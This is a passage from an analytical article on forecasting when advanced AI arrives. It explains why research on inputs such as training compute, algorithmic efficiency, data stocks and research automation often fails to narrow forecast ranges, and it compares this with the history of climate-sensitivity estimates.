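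Estimates have moved closer together in years. Astral Codex Ten says the current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Ord says "long" timelines have fallen from more than 30 years to between 10 and 20, and "short" ones now mean two to five. But people with long timelines still expect to wait about four times as long as those with short ones. Much of the convergence may be the scaling effect again, this time across a group of people.

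### Why good research can leave a range wide

Part of the reason is that measuring one input better narrows a forecast only slightly when other inputs contribute most of the variance. When a date depends on several independent inputs, their variances add on a logarithmic scale. If the gap D accounts for four-fifths of the variance in the wait and growth g for one-fifth, measuring g perfectly removes a fifth of the variance. This narrows the range by only about 11%, because its width is proportional to the square root of the variance.

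Research can also show that the original range was too narrow. Researchers who replaced Cotra's single value for algorithmic progress with a realistic interval added uncertainty to the model, even though they knew more about the subject than Cotra had. Adding data, the time between generations of AI, or the limits on parallel research to a model has the same effect. Leaving one of these out usually amounts to assuming, with no uncertainty, that it will never matter. Ord calls the time between generations a neglected but pivotal parameter, but a forecaster who adds it has to guess how far companies could shorten it.

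Sometimes people disagree about the structure of the model. The AI Futures Project assumed that each doubling of the task length AI can handle would be easier than the last, because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, making its task length infinite. A physicist commenting on the project's blog argued that a programmer does perhaps ten years of actual engineering in a career, so AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. On this view, an ordinary exponential trend with a lower threshold would be enough. The forecasters thought this reasonable, and their model lets users choose it. Existing data can't easily settle the matter, because the two trends differ most clearly at task lengths far beyond any yet tested.

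The thresholds also differ greatly. Lifland estimated that automating coding would require a task length of about 125 years, while Kokotajlo's estimate before the revision was three years. At a steady doubling time of a little over four months, that difference shifts the forecast by about two years. The shift is smaller if doublings are getting easier, so the effect of the threshold depends on another uncertain input.

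Correcting errors in a model can move a forecast as much as new evidence. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at almost everything was 2031. It rose to 2033 by July, after corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down, and to 2035 by November, with early results from a new model. By spring 2026, the median had fallen by about a year and a half. A forecaster who sees the median move four years in seven months has good reason to keep a wide range, even if each revision was an improvement.

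Forecasters often make their final ranges wider than their models' ranges to allow for errors and omissions in the models. Davidson's simulations gave an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years for takeoff, but his own was 0.3 to 20 years, mainly because the model left out sudden jumps in capability and various practical delays. Lifland moved the 90th percentile for automated coding from 2062 to 2085, citing unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Lifland had also adjusted the result of the group's previous model, moving a similar milestone from the end of 2028 to 2030, which later looked closer to the truth.

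### A comparison with climate science

The estimated range for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles, stayed wide through decades of good research. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated 1.5 to 4.5°C for the US National Research Council. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2013, after raising the lower end to 2°C in 2007. Its 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, half the original width.

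Feedbacks explain part of the delay. Without them, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. With feedbacks of combined strength f, the warming is 1.2 / (1 − f), so raising f from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the warming from 2.4 to 4°C. A modest uncertainty about clouds, the least understood feedback, therefore becomes a large uncertainty about temperature. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion have a similar problem when r, the returns to research, is near 1, because a small change in r then determines whether progress accelerates or fades.

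The IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity in its 2021 report by combining separate lines of evidence, including the physics of feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. To remain in the range, a very high or very low value had to be consistent with all of them. More detailed climate models did not narrow the range. The generation available for the report disagreed more than the previous one, partly because some models simulated clouds in a way that produced stronger warming.

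AI forecasters have fewer separate lines of evidence than climate scientists, and some of what they estimate is changing. Climate sensitivity was about the same in 2021 as in 1979. In an April 2026 report included in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, mainly because of reasoning models. Even an accurate measurement of the earlier trend would have misled forecasters about the next few years.

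### The cases compared

The table gives the main finding about each input and the best evidence that this finding led to the later research. Each study used its own method, so the "before" and "after" estimates are not always of the same quantity.

| Input | Finding | Evidence that it prompted the research | Before | After | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute requirement | Cotra's anchors differed by 13 orders of magnitude | Strong. Barnett and Besiroglu cited the width of the range as a reason for a new method | Medians from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | Middle 80% still about 18 orders of magnitude wide | No narrowing. Some forecasters now use task length or uplift instead |
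| Algorithmic efficiency | Cotra had spent the least time on it | Weak. Most studies cite a debate about scale, though Epoch had planned to supply timeline models | Halves every 2–3 years | Halves every 3–18 months, depending on the method | With faster compute growth, moves Davidson's date from 2040 to late 2034 |
| Growth in training compute | Cotra considered the hardware forecasts poorly informed | Partial. One researcher gave this as part of the motive | 3.2- to 6.9-fold a year | 4- to 6-fold a year | Narrower for the past and the next year or two, but not for the 2030s |
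| Stock of training data | None, because the models left it out | None. Research on scaling laws prompted the first estimate | No estimate | 100–1,000 trillion tokens | No rerun of a major model. Lifland allows for data by judgement |
| Research automation | Davidson ranked the effective FLOP gap second | None for the gap. METR cited models of accelerating research | Gap of 1–8 orders of magnitude | Gap unchanged. AI could do perhaps 1–10% of research tasks in late 2024 | Crox's estimate of 2.5% moves Davidson's date from 2040 to 2032 |
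| Returns to research and the role of compute | Epoch AI found that the length of a software-only acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution | Strong. Whitfill and Wu set out to replace an estimate from manufacturing | Elasticity of 0.7 | Elasticity of 2.58 or about zero | Wider. The two estimates imply opposite outcomes |
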